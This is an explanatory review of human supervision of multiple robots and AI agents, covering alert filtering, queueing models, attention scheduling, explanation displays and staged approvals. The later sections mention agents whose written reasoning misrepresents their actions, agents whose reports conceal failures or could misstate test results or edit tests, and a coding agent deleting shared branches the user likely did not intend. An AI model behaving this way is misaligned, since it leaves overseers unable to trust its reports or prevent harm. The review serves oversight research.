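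Other hospitals have had much less success with severity labels. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software classed as "very severe", and prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. Much of the problem was low precision, because the software checked for interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant patient data, such as heart measurements. One pair of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts, so correcting the rule for that pair might have helped more than adding another severity tier.

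Severity and likelihood should therefore be assessed separately. If a warning about a fatal drug interaction almost never applies but always goes to the top of the list, people learn to ignore the top of the list. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

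Acceptance rates are also a poor substitute for counting missed faults. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that people may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they have already considered the risk. If only one alert in eleven calls for action, as in the primary care study, a doctor who rejects 90 percent of alerts could be right nearly every time. A rise in acceptance from 10 to 29 percent would then mean more unnecessary changes to prescriptions. Paterno and colleagues measured how often doctors complied, which doesn't show whether patients were safer.

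### Alarm rates and alarm floods

Industrial plants have tried to limit how many alarms each operator receives. Two documents guide much of this work: EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. In both, about six alarms an hour is an acceptable long-term average for one operator. In ISA-18.2, the most an operator can manage is about 12 an hour.

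In the example, at six to 12 alerts an hour, one person could supervise 14 to 28 agents with the strict detector, but only three to seven with the sensitive one. These figures are lower than the earlier estimates of 50 and 12, which assumed that the supervisor did nothing but check alerts for 42 minutes an hour. The industrial limits are only a rough check on those estimates, because they come from experience with control rooms, where an alarm may take longer than two minutes to handle. They also cover only the number of alarms, so a plant could meet them by switching off important ones.

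Even when the average alarm rate is acceptable, there can be short periods when an operator can't keep up. Engineers call it an alarm flood when more than ten alarms reach one operator within ten minutes. Floods often have a single cause, because one failed pump can push the readings of many other machines out of range. Software agents that share a service face the same risk. If the service fails and all 20 agents raise an alert at once, a supervisor who spends two minutes on each alert will take 38 minutes to reach the last one.

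Ranking by likelihood doesn't help in a flood of alerts, since all of them are real. Grouping them by cause would let the supervisor deal with one problem instead of 20, but a separate fault in one of the agents might then go unnoticed in the group. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton and colleagues, describes a related weakness in industrial displays. Operators faced with alarms that switch on and off tend to acknowledge them before working out where they come from. On some displays, an acknowledged alarm looks like all the others that are still active, so the latest one is hard to find.

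### AI filters in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to test AI programs that filter alerts before staff see them. *A nurse-centered edge–server wearable system for real-time monitoring of occupational stress* describes one such filter, in a wearable system that detects stress in nurses. The developers compared a single detector with a two-stage version on recordings from real shifts. The two-stage version cut alerts from 10.65 to 2.10 an hour, and each version caught 14 of the 24 stress events.

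The filter cut alerts by 80 percent without missing more events, at least in this small sample. Staff would be interrupted less often, but each alert would be hardly more likely to be correct. About 9 percent of alerts were correct before filtering and 10 percent after, which suggests that the filter removed repeated alerts about real events along with false ones. Both versions missed ten of the 24 events. A simpler detector in the same comparison missed four, with 28 alerts an hour. The developers ran the test on recordings, so it measures missed events but not how people would respond to the alerts.

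Evidence from working wards is less encouraging. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies of the effects of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some cases, staff deliberately switched off alarms because they knew from experience that they couldn't keep up. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviewed nine studies of efforts to manage alarms in intensive care, such as setting alarm limits for each patient and training staff. These efforts mostly reduced the number of alarms and the fatigue they caused, but researchers rarely measured whether patients did better.

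A study of heart monitors comes closer to measuring how many patients the same staff could follow. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* followed 445 patients, nearly all of whom had a small recorder under the skin because of unexplained fainting or similar episodes. The recorders alert clinics to possible rhythm problems. After the clinics switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell 41 percent, from 4,261 to 2,509.

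The filter caused only part of that drop. Without it, staff would have had 3,516 alerts to review, which is already 745 fewer than before. The filter suppressed 1,007 of those, or 29 percent. If every alert takes equally long to review, the same staff could follow about 40 percent more patients in the same time, provided that none of the suppressed alerts showed a rhythm problem that needed treatment.

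## Does it help to schedule a supervisor's attention?

Even when every alert is real, several agents can need help at once, and the supervisor can help only one at a time. In simulations, helping robots in a good order cuts the time they spend out of action by as much as half. Experiments with real supervisors have mostly found much smaller gains, or none.

### How waits grow as the supervisor gets busier

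Queueing theory treats the supervisor as a server, like a cashier, and the agents that need help as customers. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random, handling times vary at random, and the supervisor takes requests in the order they come. If u is the supervisor's utilisation, then:

average wait = u / (1 - u)

At 50 percent utilisation, an agent's average wait equals the average time it takes to handle one request. The wait rises to 2.3 times the average handling time at 70 percent utilisation and nine times at 90 percent. Variation in handling times causes part of the wait. If every request took the same time, the average wait would be half as long.

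The simplest model assumes requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is. A second model fixes the number of agents, and because an agent that is already waiting can't make another request, the queue grows more slowly. The table applies both models to the earlier example, in which agents run for an average of 10 minutes and then need an average of 1 minute of help.

| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait, simplest model | Average wait, fixed fleet | Agents running, on average |
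|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.8 min | 0.5 min | 4.4 |
| 8 | 66% | 2.0 min | 1.1 min | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 5.1 min | 2.1 min | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 26 min | 4.6 min | 9.6 |

Going from 11 to 15 agents more than doubles the wait but keeps only slightly more than one extra agent running. Both models also assume that agents get into trouble independently, so their queue estimates don't apply when a single event stops many driverless taxis at once.

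Reordering the queue can only help agents that are already in it, and in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, queues accounted for only about 9 percent of the waiting time. A scheduler that also alerts the supervisor to unnoticed problems could save more time.

### Urgent jobs first or short jobs first

Ranking requests by importance mainly moves waiting from urgent requests to the others. At 80 percent utilisation, the average wait in the simplest model is four handling times. If a fifth of requests are urgent, and the supervisor takes these first but always finishes the current job, urgent requests wait just under one handling time and the others wait 4.8, so the average is still four. If half of all requests are urgent, the urgent ones wait 1.3 and the others 6.7. Ranking is worthwhile when delay does much more harm to some agents' work than to others', but it doesn't free any of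 the supervisor's time to oversee more agents.

Taking short jobs first can lower the robots' average downtime. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2006) gives the example of two robots that break down together, one needing 10 units of the supervisor's time and the other 5. If the supervisor starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 units, 25 in total. Starting with the shorter job reduces these to 5 and 15, 20 in total.

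It is harder to decide when the short request arrives while the supervisor is already busy. Mau and Dolan assume that an interrupted job has to start again from the beginning, as when a robot loses its grip on a soil sample. Interrupting then pays only if:

length of new job + 2 × time already spent < length of current job

A supervisor who is 3 minutes into a 10-minute job has 7 minutes left. Switching to a new job would mean repeating the first 3 minutes of work later, so switching is worthwhile only if the new job takes less than 4 minutes.

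### Results with simulated supervisors

Mau and Dolan built this comparison into a scheduling rule and tested it against first-come-first-served in simulations at Carnegie Mellon University. With a mix of short, medium and long jobs, their rule reduced total downtime by 50 to 54 percent in the larger teams. With jobs of similar length, the reduction was 30 to 36 percent. A 30 percent reduction is hard to explain, because changing the order of nearly equal jobs should hardly affect the average wait. Plain shortest-first did about as well as first-come-first-served in the same runs.

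They also counted how many of 25 robots the simulated supervisor could help within 180 time units, which was how long a robot could run unattended.

| Length of jobs | First come, first served | Mau and Dolan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 | 10.9 robots | 11.6 robots |
| 5, 25 or 45 | 6.6 robots | 11.1 robots |
| 5, 45 or 85 | 3.7 robots | 8.4 robots |
| 5, 85 or 165 | 1.8 robots | 6.5 robots |

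These figures overstate how many robots one person could keep running. In the second row, 25 robots with jobs averaging 25 units need 625 units of help, far more than the 180 available. Under the rule, the supervisor reaches more robots by leaving the long jobs until later, and Mau and Dolan acknowledge that those jobs may wait a very long time.

In further simulations, Mau (2007) found in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. This may be because irregular timing leaves the supervisor with spare time. In the fixed-fleet calculation, a supervisor with 11 agents, the number given by the original formula, is idle 16 percent of the time and could take on a twelfth if some waiting is acceptable.

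Mau and Dolan's simulation was also easier than real supervision, because the software had advance information about how long each job would take and the simulated supervisor always followed the schedule.

### Results with real supervisors

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) tested whether people can follow a queue without losing efficiency. Participants searched a simulated building for disaster victims, using robots that followed set routes but sometimes broke down. They had to mark victims on a map and steer failed robots to their next waypoint.

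In an experiment with six robots, 30 people each tried three displays. One had no alarms, another listed every failed robot, and the third showed only the robot that had failed first, hiding other alarms until the person had dealt with it. All failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair should have made no difference. People took a total of 933 seconds to turn to failed robots with the full list, compared with 1,120 with the single-alarm queue and 1,210 without alarms. Only the difference between the list and no alarms was statistically significant. People were also significantly quicker to select robots that had a victim in view with the list than with the queue.

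The researchers then ran an experiment with eight robots and another 30 people. The failures took different lengths of time to repair, so a queue that showed the shortest job first might outperform the full list.

| Average result | Full list | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
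| Victims marked wrongly | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People using the shortest-first display did not resolve more failures than those using the full list, but they left fewer victims unmarked, possibly because they spent less attention on choosing a robot. People found about the same number of victims with all three displays, so more victims must have come into view for those using the full list. Their robots covered slightly more ground, though that difference was not significant.

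Two papers on this experiment draw different conclusions. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) concludes that software can schedule a person's attention effectively, because shortest-first matched the best display on everything except missed victims. The 2014 paper concludes that the forced queues made people less efficient, because an order that is best in theory should have beaten the list. The results support shortest-first over first-come-first-served if only one alarm can be shown, but they give little reason to hide the list.

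One possible cause was that the queues sent people back and forth between distant robots, so they had to reorient themselves each time. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis and colleagues found that the distance between one selected robot and the next was about the same with the full list as with the queues, which rules out this explanation. Another possibility is that people switch more efficiently when they choose the next task themselves, but these experiments did not isolate the effect of choice.

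Imperfect automation did not change the result. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), Chien and colleagues compared the shortest-first display with the full list when the automation was 90 and 50 percent reliable, and the two displays performed equally well. People resolved more failures at the higher reliability but also reported a higher workload.

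### Dictating the next agent or suggesting it

*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) came closer to testing the kind of optimised schedule used in simulations. It used the maze game again, with eight robots. Players gained a point for each object retrieved and lost one for each robot left behind. The researchers used records of earlier games to model how people and robots behaved, then used the model to work out which robots to help first in each minute. The model predicted that following this schedule would raise the score by nearly three points.

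Twelve people then played the game in three ways. They chose robots freely, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button and got the robot the software picked. The differences in score were not statistically significant, but the average was lowest when the software picked. Interactions in that version were 1.6 seconds longer than with free choice, partly because people needed time to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into the model, its predictions fitted the results.

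The model was also sensitive to small changes in equipment. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more responsive, which cut the map search time from 20 to 15 seconds and made the original predictions wrong. Job lengths are likely to change more often in a real fleet.

Highlighting was a weak test of the schedule, because people's choices matched the schedule about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when they saw no recommendations. Eight of the 12 people liked highlighting best, and several said it drew their attention to robots they might have missed. Eight liked the "Next" button least, although it lowered reported workload.

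Advice can work better when it covers more than which robot to attend to. In *Intelligent agent supporting human–multi-robot team collaboration*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) gave non-expert supervisors of ten robots an agent that suggested what to do next, and it significantly improved the team's performance. Supervisors could ignore the advice, as they could with Crandall and colleagues' highlighting.

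*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) bases the schedule on the supervisor's own judgement. Software learns from the person's choices among a few robots, then predicts which one they would choose in a larger fleet if they could watch every robot. In a study with 12 people, the software helped participants with a simulated navigation task.

The largest reported gains come from fleets that learn from the help they receive. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) allocates human help among 100 simulated robots and uses each intervention to improve the software that controls them all. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as other methods. However, software simulated the human supervisors too, so the figure doesn't account for the time and attention that real supervisors lose when they switch between robots. The physical test used only four robot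 arms and two people.

### When to interrupt

A scheduler also has to decide when to present a request. McFarlane compared four methods in 2002: interrupting people immediately, letting them decide when to accept an interruption, having software pick a moment when they seemed less busy, and interrupting at fixed times. People who could decide when to accept an interruption performed well, but sometimes left the interrupting task too long. When interrupted immediately, people did that task promptly but made more mistakes and performed worse overall.

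One compromise is to hold alerts until a natural break in the work. Iqbal and Bailey (2008) found that computer users were less frustrated and reacted faster when software did this with notifications than when it delivered them at once. A supervisor who has just steered one robot to its waypoint is at such a break, but one who is interrupted while working out where another robot is would have to work that out again afterwards.

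The time a supervisor needs to recall an agent's situation can also make it worthwhile to handle requests in batches. If recalling the situation takes half a minute and answering each question takes another half minute, four questions from one agent take 4 minutes separately and 2.5 minutes together. But if the questions arise two minutes apart, the first one waits six minutes for the last. Batching therefore suits an agent that can do other work while it waits, or stop safely.

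Requests from different agents can also share context. Lewis and colleagues suggest that shortest-first helped people partly by grouping similar failures, which let people repeat the same kind of repair. The time saved by handling similar requests together isn't worth the delay when an agent's situation is quickly getting worse or the agent is endangering someone.

### Scheduling the agents instead

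Planners who know in advance where agents will need help can keep the agents' requests from coinciding. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider driverless vehicles that need a person to steer them through roundabouts. In an earlier test of remote driving that they cite, interventions took an average of 161 seconds. If four vehicles needed help at once, the last would wait more than 8 minutes. To avoid this, they space the vehicles so that only one at a time is in a roundabout.

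Simulations on random routes compared how long the vehicles took when carefully spaced with how long they took when sent one by one. When 30 percent of each route needed a human driver, the fan-out formula gave 3.3 vehicles. Careful spacing achieved the equivalent of 2.8 vehicles working in parallel when they took different routes and 2.3 when they took the same route. When 70 percent of the route needed a driver, careful spacing was barely faster than sending one vehicle at a time.

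These plans depend on vehicles staying far enough apart. If traffic can bring two of them close together, Nickerson and Skiena recommend sending them one at a time. Vehicles that can pull over don't need exact spacing, since each can wait outside the roundabout until the supervisor is free. So giving agents a safe place to stop may help more than improving the timetable.

### Several supervisors for one pool of agents

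Supervisors can also share their agents, so that no agent waits for one supervisor while another is free. When supervisors are busy 80 percent of the time, an agent with a single supervisor waits an average of four handling times. If two supervisors with equal workloads pool their agents, the average wait falls to 1.8 handling times. With five supervisors, it falls to 0.6.

The drawback is that the person who answers may know nothing about the agent. With two supervisors, if this makes every interaction 11 percent longer, the average wait returns to four handling times and the benefit is gone. An increase of that size is realistic. Crandall and colleagues observed an added 1.6 seconds when software picked the robot, about a tenth of the 16-to-18-second interactions measured earlier in the same game. With five supervisors, interactions would have to become about 18 percent longer to cancel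 the gain.

Nickerson and Skiena suggest having one person watch many vehicles and pass any that need help to the next free operator. The watcher can keep an overview while the operators are busy, and could brief the next operator on what has happened. But briefing takes time, and the watcher becomes a new bottleneck if many vehicles need help at once.

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) gives some idea of what a second person adds. In its experiment, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, searching a simulated area for explosives. Some had six robots that looked for bombs, while others also had eight that cleared mines. Either member of a pair could command any robot.

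With 14 robots, pairs cleared an average of 30.5 mines and people working alone cleared 28. The difference was small partly because most mines lay near building entrances and the rest were harder to find. But each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions about the surroundings than someone working alone and reported 27 percent less time pressure, so the second person added more to the supervisors' spare attention than to the number of mines cleared. Whetten and colleagues did not test whether this spare attention would help people notice faults.

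Many pairs kept some of their context by dividing the work, with one person focusing on mines and the other on bombs. Pairs that divided the mine-clearing robots more unequally cleared more mines, a strong correlation of 0.89. But there were only eight pairs, and they chose how to divide the work themselves, so better-organised pairs may have been more likely both to specialise and to do well.

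## Do explanation displays save supervisors time or cost them time?

When software chose the next robot in Crandall and colleagues' maze game, people needed extra time to work out what that robot was doing. An explanation could shorten this step, but reading it also takes time. In most experiments, explanations have made little measurable difference to how long people take. Their main benefit is helping people reject more bad advice. That benefit is hardest to get when several agents need attention at once, which happens more often as a fleet grows.

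### What an explanation can show

The usual framework for explanation displays is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It adapts the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) to information about an agent. Suppose that a drone searching for a missing person slows down. Its display could show:

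- **Level 1, the present action:** the drone is flying lower and slower.
- **Level 2, the reasons:** its camera software has detected mist, which makes people harder to see from above.
- **Level 3, the predicted outcome:** the search will take ten minutes longer. This level also covers uncertainty, such as a 40 percent chance that there is no mist.

Some experimenters test uncertainty separately from predictions, because a display can show a forecast without showing how reliable it is. Supervisors don't always need all three levels. A supervisor with little time might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

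Chen and colleagues expect more information to increase workload, because people have to read and process it. Software can offset part of the increase by doing calculations the supervisor would otherwise do, such as working out a plan's chance of success.

They also don't expect explanations to always increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, a good explanation should make people trust it less. Experiments therefore need to measure both the share of good advice that people accept and the share of bad advice they reject. A display that only made people more trusting would raise the first and lower the second.

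### When reading an explanation is worth the time

An explanation increases the number of agents one person can supervise only if it saves more time than it takes to read. The saving can come from faster checking or from mistakes that the supervisor no longer has to put right:

net time saved = checking time saved + repair time avoided - reading time

Suppose each interaction takes 1 minute. An explanation takes 10 seconds to read and saves the supervisor 30 seconds of diagnosis in half of all interactions. The average saving is 15 seconds, or 5 seconds after subtracting the reading time. In the earlier example with 1.5 minutes of waiting, this would raise fan-out only from 5 to 5.1.

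An explanation can save more time by preventing mistakes. If it prevents one mistake in every 20 interactions, and each mistake takes 5 minutes to repair, it saves another 15 seconds per interaction.

The supervisor also loses time reading explanations that lead to no action. If each of four drones displays one message a minute, and each message takes 10 seconds to read, the supervisor spends two-thirds of their time reading them all, even if every drone is doing the right thing.

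Accepting a plausible explanation without checking it saves time too, so a faster response is an improvement only if people still reject bad advice.

### RoboLeader and the convoy

US Army researchers developed RoboLeader, a software agent that plans routes for a team of robots and passes on commands, so the supervisor can deal with one agent instead of the whole team. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in an early experiment completed missions faster with RoboLeader but were no better at detecting targets. In a later experiment, giving RoboLeader more autonomy sometimes made people perform worse. The researchers suspected automation complacency, which is when people don't sufficiently check automation that usually works.

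Wright and colleagues tested whether explanations would reduce it. Each of 60 participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. They also had to spot hostile targets on camera and answer questions from their commanders. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from command gave participants the information they needed to recognise the wrong suggestions.

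One group saw only the recommendation to change the route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or six hours.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Average time to reject a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 7.5 s |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 7.5 s |
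| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 8.1 s |

Adding RoboLeader's reason for a suggestion cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds without slowing correct rejections. The reason probably helped because people could compare it with what command had told them. For example, if RoboLeader cited fog and command had just reported the road clear, the conflict was easy to see. People given reasons were also no more likely to reject good suggestions, according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review from Australia's defence research agency.

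Showing the age of the report undid most of this improvement. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A six-hour-old report of fog might or might not still be true, and people who couldn't tell seem to have relied on RoboLeader's advice instead.

The group that performed best also gave the system its lowest scores for trust and usability. Since a third of the suggestions were wrong, lower trust was reasonable. A designer who chose among the three displays by asking users which they liked would probably have rejected the most effective one.

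In a second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route, and explanations had little effect on complacency. One likely reason is that people could already see much of what they needed to judge the advice. When a display already shows that evidence, adding an explanation saves supervisors little checking.

Neither experiment shows that explanations would let someone supervise a larger convoy. The simulation paused when people acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after they decided, so nothing went wrong elsewhere while they read. They also considered only one suggestion at a time.

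### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested explanations with a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes.

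Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles. The third also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses results from Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated from the gains it reports.

| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | All decisions correct |
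|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column weights the other two by how often the agent was right. Showing the agent's reasons improved both kinds of decision by similar amounts, while showing its uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans. A supervisor who sees that the agent can't predict how fog will affect a vehicle knows what to check.

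Response times and workload did not increase detectably. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which explanations improved performance but slowed people down and increased their workload. By the fan-out formula, equal response times mean that one person could supervise about as many vehicles as before. Explanations would raise the practical limit only where missed faults, rather than lack of time, kept the fleet small.

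The benefit in a real fleet would depend on how often the agent is wrong. If it were wrong once in 20 missions, and people accepted good plans and rejected bad ones at the same rates as in the experiment, adding uncertainty information would raise the share of correct decisions by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 6 in the experiment. Those rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a bad plan have less reason to look for one.

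### More information is not always better

Results from other experiments are less consistent. Bhaskara describes one in which people chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw reasons for the routes spent longer at each checkpoint than those who saw only the routes, but their teams used less fuel. When the display also predicted how each route would affect total resources, teams used more fuel than with reasons alone, but less than with no explanation.

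In another experiment, people monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's situation best when the display showed its reasons and predictions. When the display also showed uncertainty, the advantage was no longer statistically detectable. This seems to conflict with the results from the mixed fleet, but people in that experiment had to choose between two plans, and the information about uncertainty gave them grounds for rejecting one. People monitoring the squad's robot had no such choice, so the extra information may only have given them more to read.

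Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments on explanations and similar displays. The experiments suggest that these displays improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people supervise agents or respond to their proposals. The results vary with the task, the type of agent and how well designers integrate the explanation into the main display. Van de Merwe's work on automatic collision avoidance for ships also found effects on situation awareness and performance but not on workload.

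The evidence does not settle whether explanations generally improve performance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, cite a 2020 review in which Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson considered the relationship still uncertain.

Xu, Yu and colleagues also come close to testing whether explanations offset the added workload of an extra agent. In one experiment, 12 students worked with agents that assigned uncrewed vehicles to tasks or kept ships on course. Watching two agents at once instead of one raised their average workload score from 39.8 to 48.3, even with the same total number of tasks. In a separate experiment with 22 students, explanations lowered workload from 42.1 to 36.4 and raised accuracy from about 75 to 82 percent.

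The reduction in workload was about two-thirds as large as the increase from watching a second agent. But the two figures come from separate experiments with different participants, and neither experiment varied both the number of agents and the explanations. A direct test would give people two, four and eight agents, each with and without explanations, and measure completed work and missed faults.

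The lower workload may be due to the type of explanation. The vehicle agent displayed the calculations behind its scores, and the ship agent analysed abnormal readings to help with diagnosis. Both did work that the students would otherwise have had to do. An explanation that only adds a paragraph of reasons might not reduce workload.

### Explanations from several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied what happens when several explanations appear at the same time. They made recordings of about 90 seconds each, showing simulated searches with four drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display showed the reason without the supervisor having to ask.

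In an early trial with 26 students, 83 percent failed to understand or verify all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then shortened the explanations. When the software's confidence in its decision was high, the display showed only a brief label beside the drone, such as one reporting mist and the change in flight. When confidence was low, a larger box added details and camera images.

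They tested the new design on 78 crowd workers, who each watched one recording, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone found a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. One of these had brief explanations and the other had detailed ones. Among the crowd workers, 64 percent of those who saw the brief explanations followed both events, compared with 48 percent of those who saw the detailed ones.

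This is weak evidence that the extra detail did harm. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 16 people, so the difference is two or three people. Median workload scores were also almost the same, at 86.0 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones. Both were well above the scores of 66.0 and 72.5 for recordings with a single event, which suggests that having two events affected workload more than the length of the text did.

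The experts also had trouble keeping up. One had time to read the details for only one drone, and another said that too many events came too quickly to take in. With detailed explanations, five of the seven experts confirmed from the video that there was a person but were unsure about the other event.

Brief explanations helped the experts keep track of the drones, and six of the seven knew what both drones were doing. But only two noticed that one drone was reacting to mist that didn't exist, so a supervisor can know what an agent is doing and why without noticing that it is wrong.

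People also checked less when there were more events to check. With one event, more than 80 percent of crowd workers looked at the drone's video to verify the report, or said they wanted to. With two events, only about 20 percent reported looking at both videos. Even with one event, people who checked could miss the error. Five of the seven experts accepted a report of a person when the camera was showing an object on the ground.

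Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes, but their experiment can't show this because every version of the display included some explanation. The convoy experiment did include a group that saw no explanations, and there explanations reduced the number of mistakes people accepted. But those participants could take their time and compare the explanation with messages from command, whereas the people watching the drones had to inspect moving video before the situation changed.

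The researchers recommend prioritizing explanations of decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. They also suggest limiting explanations to four pieces of information, the average number that people reported correctly. This would reduce reading time, but it depends on the software accurately measuring its own uncertainty. The false report of mist had a high confidence score, so the display with brief explanations left out the details that might have exposed the error.

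The participants only watched recordings and couldn't take control of a drone, so the results show what people noticed in the time available, but not how many drones they could have managed.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

The experiments with RoboLeader and the mixed fleet tested how well people recognise bad advice. In the mixed-fleet experiment, the information in the explanations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Supervisors could therefore trust that information and look for what the agent had left out.

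The explanations AI agents write for their own actions can be unreliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions, and other work in which agents' reports concealed failures. Agents can also misstate the results they got from other software. A supervisor who reads a misleading explanation spends time on it and may be less likely to find the fault as a result.

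The detailed record of an agent's work, often called a trace, is also hard to review. It can include written reasoning, plans, the tools the agent used, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other programs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents produce this material faster than people can properly examine it. The problem is plausible, but their position paper draws on other studies and does not measure how much time supervisors lose.

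The length of an explanation affects how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and leaves a 5,000-word trace. At 250 words a minute, the supervisor needs another 20 minutes to read it, which gives a fan-out of 2 if no agent has to wait. A 250-word summary takes 1 minute to read and gives a fan-out of 21. But if the agent writes the summary, the fan-out of 21 depends on the agent reporting its own mistakes.

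Supervisors may not notice when an explanation doesn't help. Chatbot studies cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi found that people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers overseeing AI agents also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Supervisors can avoid this problem by checking evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. A programmer can run tests on the code without knowing why the agent wrote it that way. If looking at the test results adds 1 minute to reading the summary, fan-out in the example falls from 21 to 11. That is still far more than 2, and the supervisor no longer has to take the agent's word that the program works.

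For this to work, the results have to come directly from the testing software, because an agent that misreports its reasons could also misreport a test result. If the agent can edit the tests, the supervisor also needs to know whether it has done so. Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, so an agent that deleted an unrelated file could still pass every test of the program it was asked to fix. Yet according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, experienced programmers tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

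Many tasks have no equivalent of a software test. If an agent recommends a supplier, the supervisor can verify the quoted price and delivery date. Checking whether the agent overlooked a better offer is harder and could mean repeating much of the search.

Even an unreliable account of an agent's work can save time if the supervisor uses it to decide where to look. If an agent reports that it changed three files, the supervisor can compare that claim with an automatic list of every changed file. The supervisor would spot a fourth file in seconds, even if the agent's reasons for changing the other three were false.

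## Do staged approvals reduce the supervision each agent needs?

A supervisor who checks an agent's work afterwards can find a deleted file but may not be able to restore it. Staged approval makes the agent stop at chosen points before it can do lasting harm, and lets it work alone in between. It saves supervision only if there are few stops, so the saving depends largely on which steps need a person and which software can approve. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software caught 89 percent of dangerous commands and people caught 14 percent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was testing its own product.

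### Four checkpoints in one task

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a checkpoint as a point where an agent pauses for permission, clarification or other input from a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what a person can prevent at a checkpoint. A user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program's code, some on the programmer's own computer and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

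**Goal.** Before starting, the agent could have asked which branches the user meant. Answering takes seconds and prevents the misunderstanding, but someone first has to notice that the request is ambiguous.

At the planning stage, the agent could have listed the branches it intended to delete, and the user could have removed some from the list or rejected the approach. Reviewing a plan takes longer, perhaps a minute or two, because the user has to remember what each branch is for. It also can't cover anything the agent discovers later.

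The agent could have stopped just before the risky action, with the delete command ready to run. The user would have seen exactly what was about to happen and could still have prevented it. But by then they might have been busy with another agent, and would have had to recall this one's task before judging the command.

Once the agent has finished, the user can undo its file changes if the project keeps earlier versions, but may be unable to recover branches it deleted. Reviewing the finished result often takes longer than reviewing at any other stage, because the user also has to check the parts that went right. However, they can choose when to do it.

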